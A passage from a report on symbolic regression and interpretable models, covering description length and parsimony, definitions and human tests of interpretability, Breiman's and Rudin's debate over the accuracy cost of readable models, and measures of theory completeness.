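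A Bayesian program can also return a set of formulas with their probabilities. *Bayesian Symbolic Regression via Posterior Sampling* (Bomarito, 2025) takes this approach and reports less overfitting on noisy data.

### Why parsimony helps find the truth

There are far more long formulas than short ones. In the exhaustive search for Kepler's law, there were 20 trees of up to four nodes and about 83,000 of up to ten. If a wrong formula has one chance in a thousand of fitting some dataset well by luck, the expected number of lucky fits is 0.02 among the 20 trees and about 83 among the 83,000. A good fit from a short formula is therefore much better evidence than an equally good fit from a long one, whether or not the laws of nature tend to be short.

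Favouring simpler formulas helps a great deal in tests where the right formula is known. In *A Comparative Study of Model Selection Criteria for Symbolic Regression*, Soltani, Kronberger and colleagues (2026) hid seven known formulas among altered versions that overfitted the noisy data. Ranking the candidates by training error put the true formula 62nd on average. The Bayesian information criterion, which is the Bayesian score above without the prior, raised it to 6th, and description length raised it to 5th, though the test supplied the correct noise level. Soltani and colleagues also describe a study of 20 real datasets in which no criterion was reliable. Those that favoured accuracy often overfitted, and those that favoured simplicity underfitted.

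Parsimony can improve prediction too. In *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022) generated data from known formulas and compared the formula of minimum description length with a neural network. As they reduced the noise, the formula's prediction error kept falling, but the network's error leveled off because the network still had to interpolate between data points. However, these data came from short formulas, and we can't assume that data from nature do.

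### Simple in which language?

A formula's length depends on the symbols available. If they include the tangent function, tan(x) has two nodes and a penalty of 1.4 nats. Without it, the program has to write the same function as sin(x)/cos(x), which has five nodes and a penalty of 6.9 nats. The prior odds of the two forms differ by a factor of 256.

Adding a variable can also change which planetary law is preferred. Suppose the user suspects that Kepler's law holds and adds a variable *u*, equal to a√a. The law becomes T = u, which has one node and no structural penalty. Its total with the bad instrument falls from 5.8 nats to 1.4, so it beats T = a without any new data.

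Desmond describes an example from cosmology. Cosmologists think a field φ drove inflation, a burst of rapid expansion in the early universe, but they don't know the formula for the field's energy. They have effectively three numbers to test candidate formulas against. The formula with the shortest description length was exp(−exp(exp(exp(φ)))). Its six nodes take only 6.6 nats to encode because it repeats one symbol, but Desmond thinks it is unlikely to come from any sensible theory of particle physics. With the same list of operators, a well-known model by Alexei Starobinsky ranked 1,272nd.

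*Optimal Inflationary Potentials* (2023) replaces the k log n term with a prior from a small language model trained on existing formulas. When those formulas come from a catalogue of published inflation theories, the prior favours more ordinary expressions, such as θ₀(θ₁ + (log φ)²). *Priors for symbolic regression* (2023) reports a similar improvement on astrophysical data, but on standard benchmarks description length without the learned prior usually did best. However, a prior learned from published theories assigns a low probability to a really new kind of law.

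The penalty for the corrections grows with every observation while the prior stays fixed. Guimerà and Sales-Pardo therefore expect any prior that doesn't rule out the true formula to stop mattering once there is enough data, though three numbers are too few.

### When the truth is too expensive

Nature need not be simple. The overfitting argument gives people a reason to distrust a complicated formula when the evidence is thin, but it doesn't show that the truth is short. Bartlett and colleagues say that using description length doesn't even require assuming that a true formula exists.

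Results from Bartlett and colleagues show why it is risky to take the best-scoring formula literally. Their best formula for 32 measurements of the universe's expansion makes the square of the expansion rate proportional to (1 + z)², where *z* measures how much light has been stretched on its way to us. It beats the standard Friedmann equation by 7.1 nats, or odds of about 1,240 to 1. Taken literally, it describes a universe with no matter or dark energy, only curved space. The researchers suggest instead that the exponent 2 is a compromise between 3, the exponent for matter, and 0, the exponent for dark energy. The two formulas barely differ over the range of the data, so the shorter one scores better.

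Desmond reports a check of the method on another problem, the motion of stars and gas in galaxies. The method favoured formulas that disagreed, at very low accelerations, with modified Newtonian dynamics, a rival to dark matter. It did the same on artificial data made with one of the theory's own formulas, so the disagreement is not strong evidence against the theory.

Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues worked out roughly when this has to happen. They compared the true formula with a trivial one, a constant, and asked at what noise level the trivial one gives the shorter description. For large *N* the answer is about

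s = √( N⟨δ²⟩ / (2Δ + (p − 1) log N) )

Here ⟨δ²⟩ is the average squared difference between the two formulas, Δ is how many more nats the true formula's structure takes to encode, and p − 1 is how many more constants it has. The same comparison works for Kepler's law and T = a, but the log N term vanishes because neither has any fitted constants. N⟨δ²⟩ is 0.161 and Δ is 4.4, which gives a limit of 0.135 years, or 49 days. If the observer's typical error is larger than that, the wrong formula scores better on average with four measurements. Four times as many measurements would double the limit.

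This is an upper bound, since some other wrong formula may overtake the true one sooner. In one of their experiments, with 100 data points, the true formula always won at low noise. It began to lose on some datasets once the noise passed about 0.6, and it lost on nearly all of them above 2. A better search can't fix this, because another formula scores better on the data. Somebody with knowledge beyond the data, such as a physicist with a theory of gravity, may still identify the right one.

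Predictive accuracy is a poor guide to whether the simple formula is the true one. When noise is well above the limit, the simple formula predicts about as well as the true one, because the noise is much larger than the difference between them. Predictions are worst near the limit, where Guimerà and Sales-Pardo find that quite different formulas can have almost the same description length. They say this is the usual situation with real data.

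Many programs fail long before any such limit. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) compares methods on 14 standard problems about systems that change over time. With 10% noise, the recovery rate of Operon, a genetic program, fell from 86% to 5%, while the best method still recovered 65%. On the Feynman equations, Operon's formulas grew from 70 nodes to 89 as it fitted the noise.

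### Nobody in the formula

A program can compute every one of these scores from the data, a tree, a list of symbols and some constants, without anyone reading the result. People influence the scores only indirectly. A PySR user can decide that an exponential counts as three nodes, and a prior learned from published theories reflects what physicists have written before. But no term depends on whether a person can explain the formula or say where it should fail. For example, sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) and sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) have the same structural cost, though sums of waves are common in physics and a sine of a sine is rare.

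Newton's version of Kepler's law does badly on a score that weighs simplicity against accuracy. For the planets alone, it needs more symbols to make the same predictions, and explaining why the distance is cubed doesn't improve its score. If the data also included the orbits of Jupiter's moons, its wider reach could improve its score, because one theory would cover both sets of orbits. The score would still not depend on whether any astronomer understood the theory.

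## Is a short formula an understandable one, and can understanding be measured?

People who build equation-finding programs often assume that a short formula is one people can understand. Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, reviewed 16 papers from the field to see what researchers mean when they call an equation interpretable. Few of the papers define the word, so Rowan and Doostan often had to infer its meaning from context.

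Across 16 papers, an understandable equation meant three different things. It may be sparse, which means that it is compact and uses familiar functions. It may be transparent, which means that a reader can easily tell how it behaves over a wide range of inputs. Or it may have a known mechanism, which means that people know the physical process behind each term. All 16 papers used the first meaning, eight also used the second, and only two used the third.

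### A beam and a student

Rowan and Doostan's main example is a thought experiment. Somebody clamps one end of an elastic beam, pushes on the free end with a force *F*, and measures how far that end moves, *u*. A program then finds the formula u = λ₁F − λ₂F². With made-up constants, and with newtons and centimetres as the units, it might be

u = F − 0.05F²

This formula is both sparse and transparent. It predicts that the end of the beam moves 5 cm under a push of 10 newtons, less under a harder push, and not at all under 20 newtons. An engineer knows that pushing harder doesn't bring a beam back, and so wouldn't use the formula beyond 10 newtons.

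The engineer also recognizes the terms. The first is the ordinary elastic response, and the second makes the beam stiffer as it bends further. For a uniform beam, textbooks give λ₁ as L³/3EI, where *L* is the length, *E* the stiffness of the material and *I* a number that depends on the shape of the cross-section. The engineer can therefore predict, without measuring, that a beam twice as long will bend eight times as far under a light load.

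An engineer could object to the formula itself. It gives a movement of 5 cm for a push of 10 newtons in one direction, but 15 cm for the same push in the opposite direction. Leaving aside its weight, a straight beam should bend equally easily in both directions, so the correction ought to involve F³ instead of F².

Now let *F* be the hours a student spends preparing for a test, and *u* the marks by which the student beats the class average. The formula is as short as before and the curve has the same shape, but nobody can say what the two terms stand for. On the curve, marks fall after ten hours of study. This might be due to exhaustion, or it might be an artefact like the beam's return, and the formula doesn't help anyone decide which. Rowan and Doostan conclude that the interpretation of the beam formula came from what the engineer already knew.

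Even the student's formula has some content. It puts everyone who studies between 0 and 20 hours at or above the average, which can't be true of a class where everyone studies, say, 5 to 15 hours. But noticing this also takes outside knowledge, in this case of what an average is.

### The gas law before molecules

The ideal gas law is a real example of a short formula that people used long before they knew its mechanism. It says that

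pV = nRT

where *p* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *n* the amount of it, *T* its absolute temperature and *R* a constant. Émile Clapeyron put it together from older laws in 1834. Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell worked out the molecular account in detail only in the late 1850s.

In that account, a molecule of mass *m* bounces back and forth along a box of length *L*. If its speed in that direction is *v*, it hits a given end wall once every 2L/v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so its average force on the wall is mv²/L. Adding up the forces of *N* molecules and dividing by the area of the wall gives

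pV = Nm⟨v²⟩

where ⟨v²⟩ is the average of v². Comparing the two formulas shows that temperature measures the energy of the molecules' motion. The derivation also shows where the law should fail. It treats molecules as points that ignore one another, so it should go wrong when the gas is dense or cold enough for their size and mutual attraction to matter. Johannes van der Waals corrected it for both in 1873. Nothing in pV = nRT suggests either correction.

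Rowan and Doostan also argue that a long formula can be easier to interpret than a short one. One paper they reviewed gives a formula for the energy that a rubber-like material stores when deformed. The formula has 11 fitted constants and exponentials inside logarithms, but they call it interpretable because engineers know exactly what role it plays in the theory of elastic materials. They would say the same of a large neural network in that role.

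Knowing a component's role makes the theory around it comprehensible, but doesn't seem enough to make the component itself comprehensible. Comprehending a result includes being able to say where it should fail, and an engineer who knows that a network represents stored energy still can't say at what deformation its numbers will go wrong.

### Can a discovery be both new and interpretable?

Rowan and Doostan propose that a learned model is interpretable if people can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it supplies an empirical part of a theory derived that way. Gambhir and colleagues would call this explainability. By this definition, the basic principles are never interpretable, because there is nothing deeper to derive them from. So a program that found a new basic principle would return something nobody could interpret. Rowan and Doostan doubt that a discovery can be both novel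 and interpretable when people lack the relevant prior knowledge.

They illustrate this with an imaginary equation for the concentration *c* of a substance in a moving fluid:

∂c/∂t + λ₁ ∂c/∂x − λ₂ ∂²c/∂x² − λ₃c + λ₄|∂c/∂x|c = 0

The λ₁ term describes the flow carrying the substance along, the λ₂ term describes it spreading out, and the λ₃ term describes a reaction that produces it. The last term is unfamiliar. Rejecting terms for being unfamiliar would prevent the program from ever discovering anything new, but keeping this one leaves a part of the equation that nobody can interpret. A program can be limited to terms with a known physical meaning, as the one in one of the 16 papers is, but then it finds only known mechanisms.

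Real discoveries fit this argument only in part. PySR's correction for the masses of galaxy clusters was new, but astronomers could explain it from what they already knew about clusters. Max Planck's radiation law was harder to explain. In October 1900 he found a formula that fitted the light from hot bodies, and by December he had derived it, but only by assuming that energy comes in fixed portions. Nobody could explain that assumption, which is what Rowan and Doostan would expect.

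But people can read, dispute and test a principle they can't derive. According to Rowan and Doostan, Christiaan Huygens thought gravitational attraction absurd, and Leibniz tried to account for it with a kind of fluid. Both could still read Newton's law and argue with it. In the same way, a chemist can read the unfamiliar term above. It removes the substance fastest where the concentration is high and changes steeply from place to place, so the chemist can test it by setting up a steep gradient and seeing whether the substance disappears. The conclusion is close to true by definition if "interpretable" means "derived from accepted principles". It is much weaker as a claim about comprehensibility, which involves more than derivation.

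Sparsity is still useful on this account because a short equation may one day be derived from a theory, as Newton did with Kepler's laws, whereas nobody is likely to derive the exact weights of a deep network.

### Michie's test

If the length of a formula doesn't show how comprehensible it is, people need another measure. Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, proposed one in 1988. He called a learning program weak if it only predicts better as it gets more data, and strong if it also expresses what it has learned in symbolic form. An ultra-strong program must also teach its hypothesis to people, who must then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

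The criterion attracted little experimental work for decades, and a standard 1997 textbook defined machine learning by performance alone. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues turned Michie's idea into a test. People study a program briefly and then answer questions about new cases, and the program's comprehensibility is the proportion they get right. The programs were sets of if-then rules that a machine can learn from examples.

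In one trial, 78 cognitive science students read rules for family relations such as "grandparent", with the meaningful names removed. The rules for "great-grandparent" take eight lines when written only in terms of mothers and fathers, but three when "parent" is defined first. The shorter version helped only in some conditions, and even there the effect was not quite significant (p = 0.09). "Ancestor" has a short definition that refers to itself, which Muggleton and colleagues report that people found difficult. Students who could give the rules a sensible name, like "grandparent", answered significantly more questions correctly.

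The other trial applied Michie's test, with 43 students and a made-up chemistry in which some pairs of substances react and give off heat. The hidden rule had the same logical structure as "grandparent". One group of 22 first tried to work out the rule from examples, and only one student succeeded. The 21 who failed then answered an average of 1.76 questions out of 7 correctly. After reading the machine's rules, they averaged 5.24. Practice might explain part of that gain, but a separate group of 21 who saw the rules without trying the examples first still averaged 4.33, more than a standard deviation above 1.76.

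This large effect shows that a machine can find a rule that people can use but can't find themselves. It doesn't show that anybody understood why the substances reacted, because the chemistry was invented and the reactions had no underlying reason. A student could get full marks just by following the rules, as someone could correctly calculate test marks from hours of study.

### When explanations made people worse

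Michie's test can also come out negative. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, define the effect of an explanation as

effect = (average score with the machine's explanation) − (average score from examples alone)

and call an explanation harmful if the effect is below zero.

Researchers trained a program to win at noughts and crosses and turned the rules it learned into text and pictures. Trials with university students, German schoolchildren and online workers found no consistent effect, partly because many of the adults already played well. So the researchers disguised the game as the Island Game, in which players take turns claiming territories from a set of nine and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations are the same as in noughts and crosses, but few people notice.

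Of 90 online participants, the researchers analysed 58 whose initial play was middling, with 29 in each group. Everyone answered 15 questions before training and 15 afterwards. The machine's rules covered three situations:

- For a win in one move, the rule was to make the winning move. The explanation had no significant effect.
- For a win in two moves, the rule was to find a move that leaves you with two lines needing one more territory and your opponent with none. People who read this did better than people who had only seen examples (p = 0.028).
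- For a win in three moves, the rule was to threaten one line, so that whatever the opponent does, you can then apply the two-move rule. People who read this got worse (p = 0.005).

A smaller trial with 13 students found no clear effect.

Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation doesn't help if following it takes as much effort as solving the problem directly, which fits the one-move rule. It does harm if the theory is too complicated to learn, because people then pick up only part of it.

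To measure how complicated a theory is, they count the programs a learner might have to search through to find it:

B = mⁿ p^((1+j)n)

Here *n* is the number of rules in the program, *m* the number of templates for a rule, *p* the number of basic relations and *j* the most conditions a rule can have. In the Island Game, *m* is 4 and *p* and *j* are both 2, so each additional rule multiplies the number of possible programs by 32. The researchers used participants' written descriptions of their strategies to put the limit at two rules for the online group and four for the students, which allows about 1,000 possible programs for the first group and a million for the second. The three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives 34 billion possible programs.

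People probably don't learn by searching a space like this, and the limits come from the same trial they are supposed to explain. The idea of a window is more convincing than the numbers. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) traces it to Michie, who wrote of a "human window" of programs that require neither too much memory nor too much calculation. For the planets, Kepler's law is well inside the window. A table of every possible distance and period would be too much to remember, and working out each orbit step by step from Newton's law would be too much to calculate.

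King thinks ultra-strong learning should be a central objective for AI scientists, and adds that different scientists may need different explanations. The trials support his second point, since the limit was different for online workers and students. A program's comprehensibility score therefore depends on which group of readers is tested. For a new result in particle physics, the relevant group might be a few hundred people, most of whom would not have time to take a comprehension test.

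### A formula for readability

A search may generate thousands of candidate formulas in an hour, too many to test each one on people. One alternative is to test people once, fit a model to their answers, and use the model in the search program.

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, ran an online survey on the interpretability of formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas and collected responses from 334 people, mostly through university mailing lists, Reddit and Twitter. Each person answered eight multiple-choice questions.

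Half of the questions tested whether people could work out a formula's output. One asked for the value of (5x₁ + 1) ÷ cos(x₂ − 3.14) when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. The top is 41 and the cosine is nearly −1, so the answer is about −41. The rest tested whether people could see how a formula behaves as one variable changes. For example, one asked whether 5√sin(x − 3.14) is always defined when *x* runs from −1 to 1. It isn't, because the sine is negative when *x* is positive in that range.

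The researchers multiplied the proportion of correct answers by people's average confidence, and fitted a simple formula to the result:

score = 79.1 − 0.2ℓ − 0.5n₁ − 3.4n₂ − 4.5n₃

Here ℓ is the number of nodes, n₁ the number of operations, n₂ the number of operations other than the four arithmetic ones, and n₃ the number of times one such operation sits directly inside another. Applied to some formulas from earlier in this report, it gives:

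| Formula | ℓ | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78.9 |
| Kepler's law, a × √a | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73.9 |
| The overfitted cubic | 13 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 73.5 |
| sin(x₁) + sin(x₂) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 69.8 |
| sin(sin(x₁ + x₂)) | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 65.3 |

The score separates the last two formulas, which description length could not do. But Kepler's law scores the same as the cubic that predicted a period of minus 99 years for Jupiter. And the beam formula scores 76.2 whether it describes a beam or a student, because the score, like the survey questions, doesn't account for what the variables mean.

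Virgolin and colleagues also had only 73 data points after merging formulas with the same four counts. Their model accounts for about half of the variation, and its average error of 26% is larger than any difference in the table.

Virgolin and colleagues then used the score in a genetic program that looked for formulas with low error and high readability, and compared it with one that looked for low error and few nodes. They ran each program 50 times on 13 datasets. The most accurate formulas from each run of the readability search usually had lower errors than those from the other search. On data about the cooling needs of buildings, for example, the median training error was 0.099 instead of 0.149. The readability formulas were often longer but used fewer sines, exponentials and logarithms. Virgolin and colleagues attribute the lower errors to a more varied population, since a score with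 four components lets more kinds of formula survive. They judged the readability of the new formulas themselves and did not test them on new people, so the experiment shows that such a score is practical but not that it improves understanding.

Another option is to ask experts. SRBench, the usual benchmark for symbolic regression, measures interpretability by the size of the formula on real data and by whether the program recovers the exact formula on artificial data. In *SRBench++*, de Franca, Virgolin and colleagues (2025) object that size is only one of many things experts consider. Their version compares 12 algorithms and includes experts' judgements of formulas for a problem in the experts' own field. Experts can use knowledge that the survey left out and notice when a term has no plausible meaning. But an expert's opinion that a formula is clear is weaker evidence of understanding than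 a correct answer to a question about it. Experts may also prefer formulas that fit what they already believe, which would count against the unfamiliar terms that worry Rowan and Doostan.

### Language models as readers

Language models are much cheaper than experts, and some programs already use them to judge formulas. In *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (2026), a model scores each candidate partly on "physical interpretability". It is instructed to compare accuracy first, then error, then interpretability, so interpretability matters mainly when the candidates fit about equally well.

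Language models are reliable at some related tasks. Shojaee and colleagues had GPT-4o decide whether a program's formula was mathematically equivalent to the hidden law, and it agreed with human evaluators in 123 of 130 cases. *SR-Scientist* (2025) asks another OpenAI model the same kind of question ten times and sends any split vote to a person. In a preliminary study of 121 cases, the unanimous votes matched human judgement 98.3% of the time. Anyone can check these answers by algebra, whereas whether a formula is understandable depends on the reader.

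In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) compared models' ratings of explanations with what people learned. The task was to find the one faulty gate in an electrical circuit by choosing the most informative test. If the fault could be in any of eight places, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, while one that splits them one and seven yields only 0.54 bits. A program learned to split the possibilities evenly, and language models wrote explanations of this strategy. Three models then graded the explanations on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail.

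The graders preferred the new explanations to those a single model wrote without help. On two older tasks, including the Island Game, they also preferred the models' explanations to the hand-made templates used in trials where people had learned something. But a high grade did not always mean that an explanation was even correct. For one part of the circuit task, the researchers had to reject several high-scoring explanations for ignoring the circuit's structure.

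The human trial had 144 participants after exclusions. Of these, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received the models' explanations, and 42 received short explanations by experts. The three groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32) or on similar problems about blocked water pipes (p = 0.85) and searching a sorted list (p = 0.41).

The researchers then looked at the 56 people who had done well on their first question. In the circuit task, those with the experts' explanations beat those with no explanation by about one standard deviation (d = 1.08), and beat those with the models' explanations by nearly as much (d = 0.97). Those with the models' explanations did no better than those with no explanation. This analysis was exploratory and the subgroups were small, so the advantage of the experts' explanations needs another trial. The finding that the models'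 explanations didn't help is better supported, because it also appeared in the main analysis, which the researchers had registered in advance.

Ai and colleagues think length was the problem. The experts stated the decision rule briefly, while the models wrote longer and more structured texts, and the grading criteria didn't penalize an explanation for being harder to follow than the task. The graders were models from early 2025, and newer ones with better instructions might do better, but testing this would require comparing their grades with human results again.

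A model can more safely check whether an explanation is faithful. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) notes that even fairly small formulas can be hard for experts without a strong mathematical background, so a description in words may help them. Language models write such descriptions fluently but sometimes get the mathematics wrong. The paper proposes translating the description back into a formula and comparing it with the original. If the two differ, one of the translations is wrong, and finding this out doesn't require guessing what a human reader would think.

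One could also give Michie's exam to a language model, by showing one copy only the examples and another copy both the examples and the explanation. If the second copy did better, the explanation would contain usable information, provided the theory wasn't already in the model's training data. But a person might still be unable to use it. A current model could probably keep track of the seven rules for winning the Island Game in three moves easily, so the explanation would pass this test even though it made people play worse.

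## How much accuracy does comprehensibility cost?

Nobody has a good general measure of comprehensibility, but some cases are clear enough for a rough estimate of how much accuracy is lost. Researchers can compare models that people can read, such as a short formula or a decision tree with seven leaves, with models that they can't, such as a hundred trees that vote. The loss on a given problem is the accuracy of the best opaque model minus that of the best readable one. Researchers can only compare the best models found so far, so a large gap may just mean that nobody has looked hard enough for a readable model.

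### Breiman's forests

A decision tree asks a series of questions, such as whether a patient is over 65, until it reaches a leaf that gives its prediction. A random forest grows a hundred or so trees on randomly varied versions of the data and lets them vote. The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests, his own invention, an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. These are some of his results, as percentages of wrong predictions on test data:

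| Dataset | Single tree | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 |
| Printed letters | 12.4 | 3.4 |

Breiman called the conflict between simplicity and accuracy the "Occam dilemma". He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand why the model works.

In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), Leo Breiman criticized most statisticians for assuming that some simple formula had produced their data. They fitted its coefficients and drew conclusions about nature from them, he wrote, often without checking whether the formula predicted anything. If the formula imitates nature poorly, he argued, those conclusions may be wrong. He proposed treating nature as a black box and judging every model by its predictions on new data.

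### Rudin's three rules

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about tables whose columns mean something to people, like age or number of arrests. On such data, she says, deep networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models.

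Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS learned a list of three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

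It predicts no arrest for everyone else, and its rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says people could interpret it if the company published it. But she adds that standard machine learning methods predict rearrest about as well as readable ones.

She had a different experience with New York's electricity grid, where her team predicted failures from messy records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved the predictions significantly.

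In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) argues that Breiman compared his random forests with weak alternatives. His single trees came from CART, a 1984 algorithm that picks questions by rules of thumb, while newer programs search for the most accurate small tree. She also recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores, replied to Breiman in 2001 with a counterexample, a readable scorecard that had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm.

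### When many models fit equally well

Both sides rely on the fact that very different models often predict about equally well. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. For instance, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and many of the resulting equations may have errors within 1% of the lowest. Breiman took this as a reason not to infer nature's mechanism from any one model. Rudin and her co-authors argue that with so many good models, at least one is probably readable.

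Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define the Rashomon set of a class of models F as

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ }

where L(f) is the share of the training data that model *f* gets wrong, f̂ is the best model in the class, and θ is a tolerance. If the best model is wrong 27% of the time and θ is 0.01, every model with an error of up to 28% belongs to the set. Researchers typically allow a drop in accuracy of 1 to 3%, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025).

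*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives a geometric argument that a readable model can predict nearly as well as the best one. It treats models as points, with two models close together if their predictions differ little, and assumes that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ. The Rashomon set is the set of models that predict nearly as well as the best. If it contains a whole ball of radius δ centred on a complicated model, it also contains that model's simple neighbour, which lies inside the ball. If it contains four such balls that don't overlap, it contains at least four simple models.

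How much accuracy is lost depends largely on whether there is a simple model close to the most accurate one. That is plausible if "simple" includes decision trees of moderate depth or sums of curves, but much less plausible if it includes only straight lines.

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the effect with credit records used to predict who will default on a loan. The credit-scoring company FICO released the records for a contest in explaining opaque models, and the organizers thought no readable model would be accurate enough.

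| Model | Readable? | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer neural network | no | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees | no | 72.3% |
| Tree with seven leaves | yes | about 72% |
| Logistic regression | yes | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | yes | 73.8% |

Accuracy varied by about two points between test samples, so the models' ranking means little. But the models rely on different information. Scrambling the column that holds an outside agency's risk estimate raises the loss of the boosted trees by 18%, but that of the additive risk model by only 1%. People who read different models would therefore come away with different explanations of why borrowers default. This should matter to a scientist looking for the mechanism, though it may not matter to a lender.

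### What noise does to the gap

Semenova and colleagues trace the Rashomon effect to noise, meaning outcomes that the recorded variables don't fully determine. Noise makes a model's measured error vary more from sample to sample, so models that fit the training data well do worse on new data. Analysts who check for this switch to simpler models. Among simple models, a larger fraction are close to the best. The researchers observed this on 19 datasets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

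A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a complicated model is wrong about 2% of people and a simple one about 10%. Now flip each recorded outcome with probability ρ. A model with true error *e* will appear to have an error of

e(1 − ρ) + (1 − e)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e

With 30% of outcomes flipped, the two models' error rates become 30.8% and 34%, and the gap between them shrinks from 8 points to 3.2. In a test on 1,000 people, chance typically moves an error rate of 34% by about 1.5 points, so the models are now hard to tell apart.

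Whether the simple model is really as good depends on the source of the noise. If clerks recorded the outcomes wrongly, the complicated model is still right for about 98% of people and the simple one for about 90%, but the bad records hide the difference. If the uncertainty is in the world, such as whether a released prisoner will find a job, neither model could have used that information. Noise in scientific data often comes from measurement error, which is like the clerks' mistakes. With the careless observer's worst instrument, T = a looked better than Kepler's law until more observations reversed the result.

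Without noise, the argument for a simple model can fail. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a complicated function that determines every outcome exactly, so very few models fit well. Rudin accepts that neural networks dominate image recognition and language, which she counts as non-noisy problems. Some noise-free problems are still easy, though. Almost any method can read clearly written digits, because they look so different from one another.

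### The share of what is achievable

An error rate by itself doesn't show how much better a theory could have done. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, compare a theory with both a naive guess and the best prediction anyone could make from the same information:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) ÷ (naive error − lowest achievable error)

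Suppose researchers show people lotteries, such as an even chance of winning $100 or nothing, and ask what sure payment they would like just as much. The naive guess is the lottery's average payout, here $50. Say this guess has a mean squared error of 100 over all the lotteries and a theory of risk has an error of 62, a reduction of only 38%. People give different answers to the same lottery, so a predictor that sees only the lottery can do no better than the average answer to each one. If that leaves an error of 60, the theory's completeness is (100 − 62) ÷ (100 − 60), or 95%.

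When there are many answers to each question, researchers can estimate the lowest achievable error from a table of average answers. Otherwise they can estimate it with an opaque machine learning model. The shortfall from 100% is the accuracy lost by using the readable theory.

Fudenberg and colleagues found that prospect theory, in which people overweight small probabilities and feel losses more than gains, captures about 95% of the predictable variation for real lotteries. The leading theories of how people play an unfamiliar game did less well, and those of how people try to write down random coin flips captured only a small fraction. Researchers would therefore gain little accuracy by replacing the readable theory of risk unless they collected new kinds of information, but they could predict the coin flips much better from the data they already have.

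The percentage depends on the dataset as well as the theory. If the researchers also recorded each person's age, and this brought the lowest achievable error down to 40, the same theory would be only 63% complete. A theory can also score well just because it is flexible enough to fit anything. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) therefore pairs completeness with restrictiveness, a measure of how badly the theory fits made-up data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) averages a theory's error over a range of values for its constants, so the score no longer depends only on the values that happen to fit best.

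A model can have high completeness and still make many mistakes. On Breiman's printed letters, a blind guess is wrong about 96% of the time. If the forest's error is the lowest achievable, the single tree is 90% complete, but it makes more than three times as many mistakes as the forest. The same caution applies to the statistician David Hand's older finding, cited in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), that simple models often have more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

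### Formulas and tables

In 2021, William La Cava and colleagues published the first version of SRBench, a symbolic regression benchmark that compared 14 formula-finding methods with seven standard machine learning methods on 252 problems. *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025) counts 122 of these problems as having no known formula. On those 122, the genetic program Operon ranked first for accuracy, ahead of large ensembles of trees, and its formulas were far smaller than the ensembles.

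This result may overstate how accurate formulas are, because about half of the 122 datasets were artificial data generated from formulas. Operon's formulas also tend to have dozens of nodes, and few people could explain formulas that long. Success on general benchmarks may not carry over to a particular science. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) describes a test of 12 methods on 28 cosmology datasets, in which most methods did poorly.

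Opaque models have meanwhile improved on ordinary tables. The newest are networks pretrained on huge numbers of artificial tables, which then predict the missing entries of a new table without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 41 methods on BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 real datasets. The figures below show, for each method, how much lower the error of the best method on each dataset was, averaged across datasets.

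| Method | Predicting numbers (44 datasets) | Predicting categories (98 datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular, a pretrained network | 3.5% | 9.7% |
| LightGBM, boosted trees | 7.9% | 21.6% |
| Random forest | 14.4% | 27.6% |
| Linear model | 24.5% | 31.0% |

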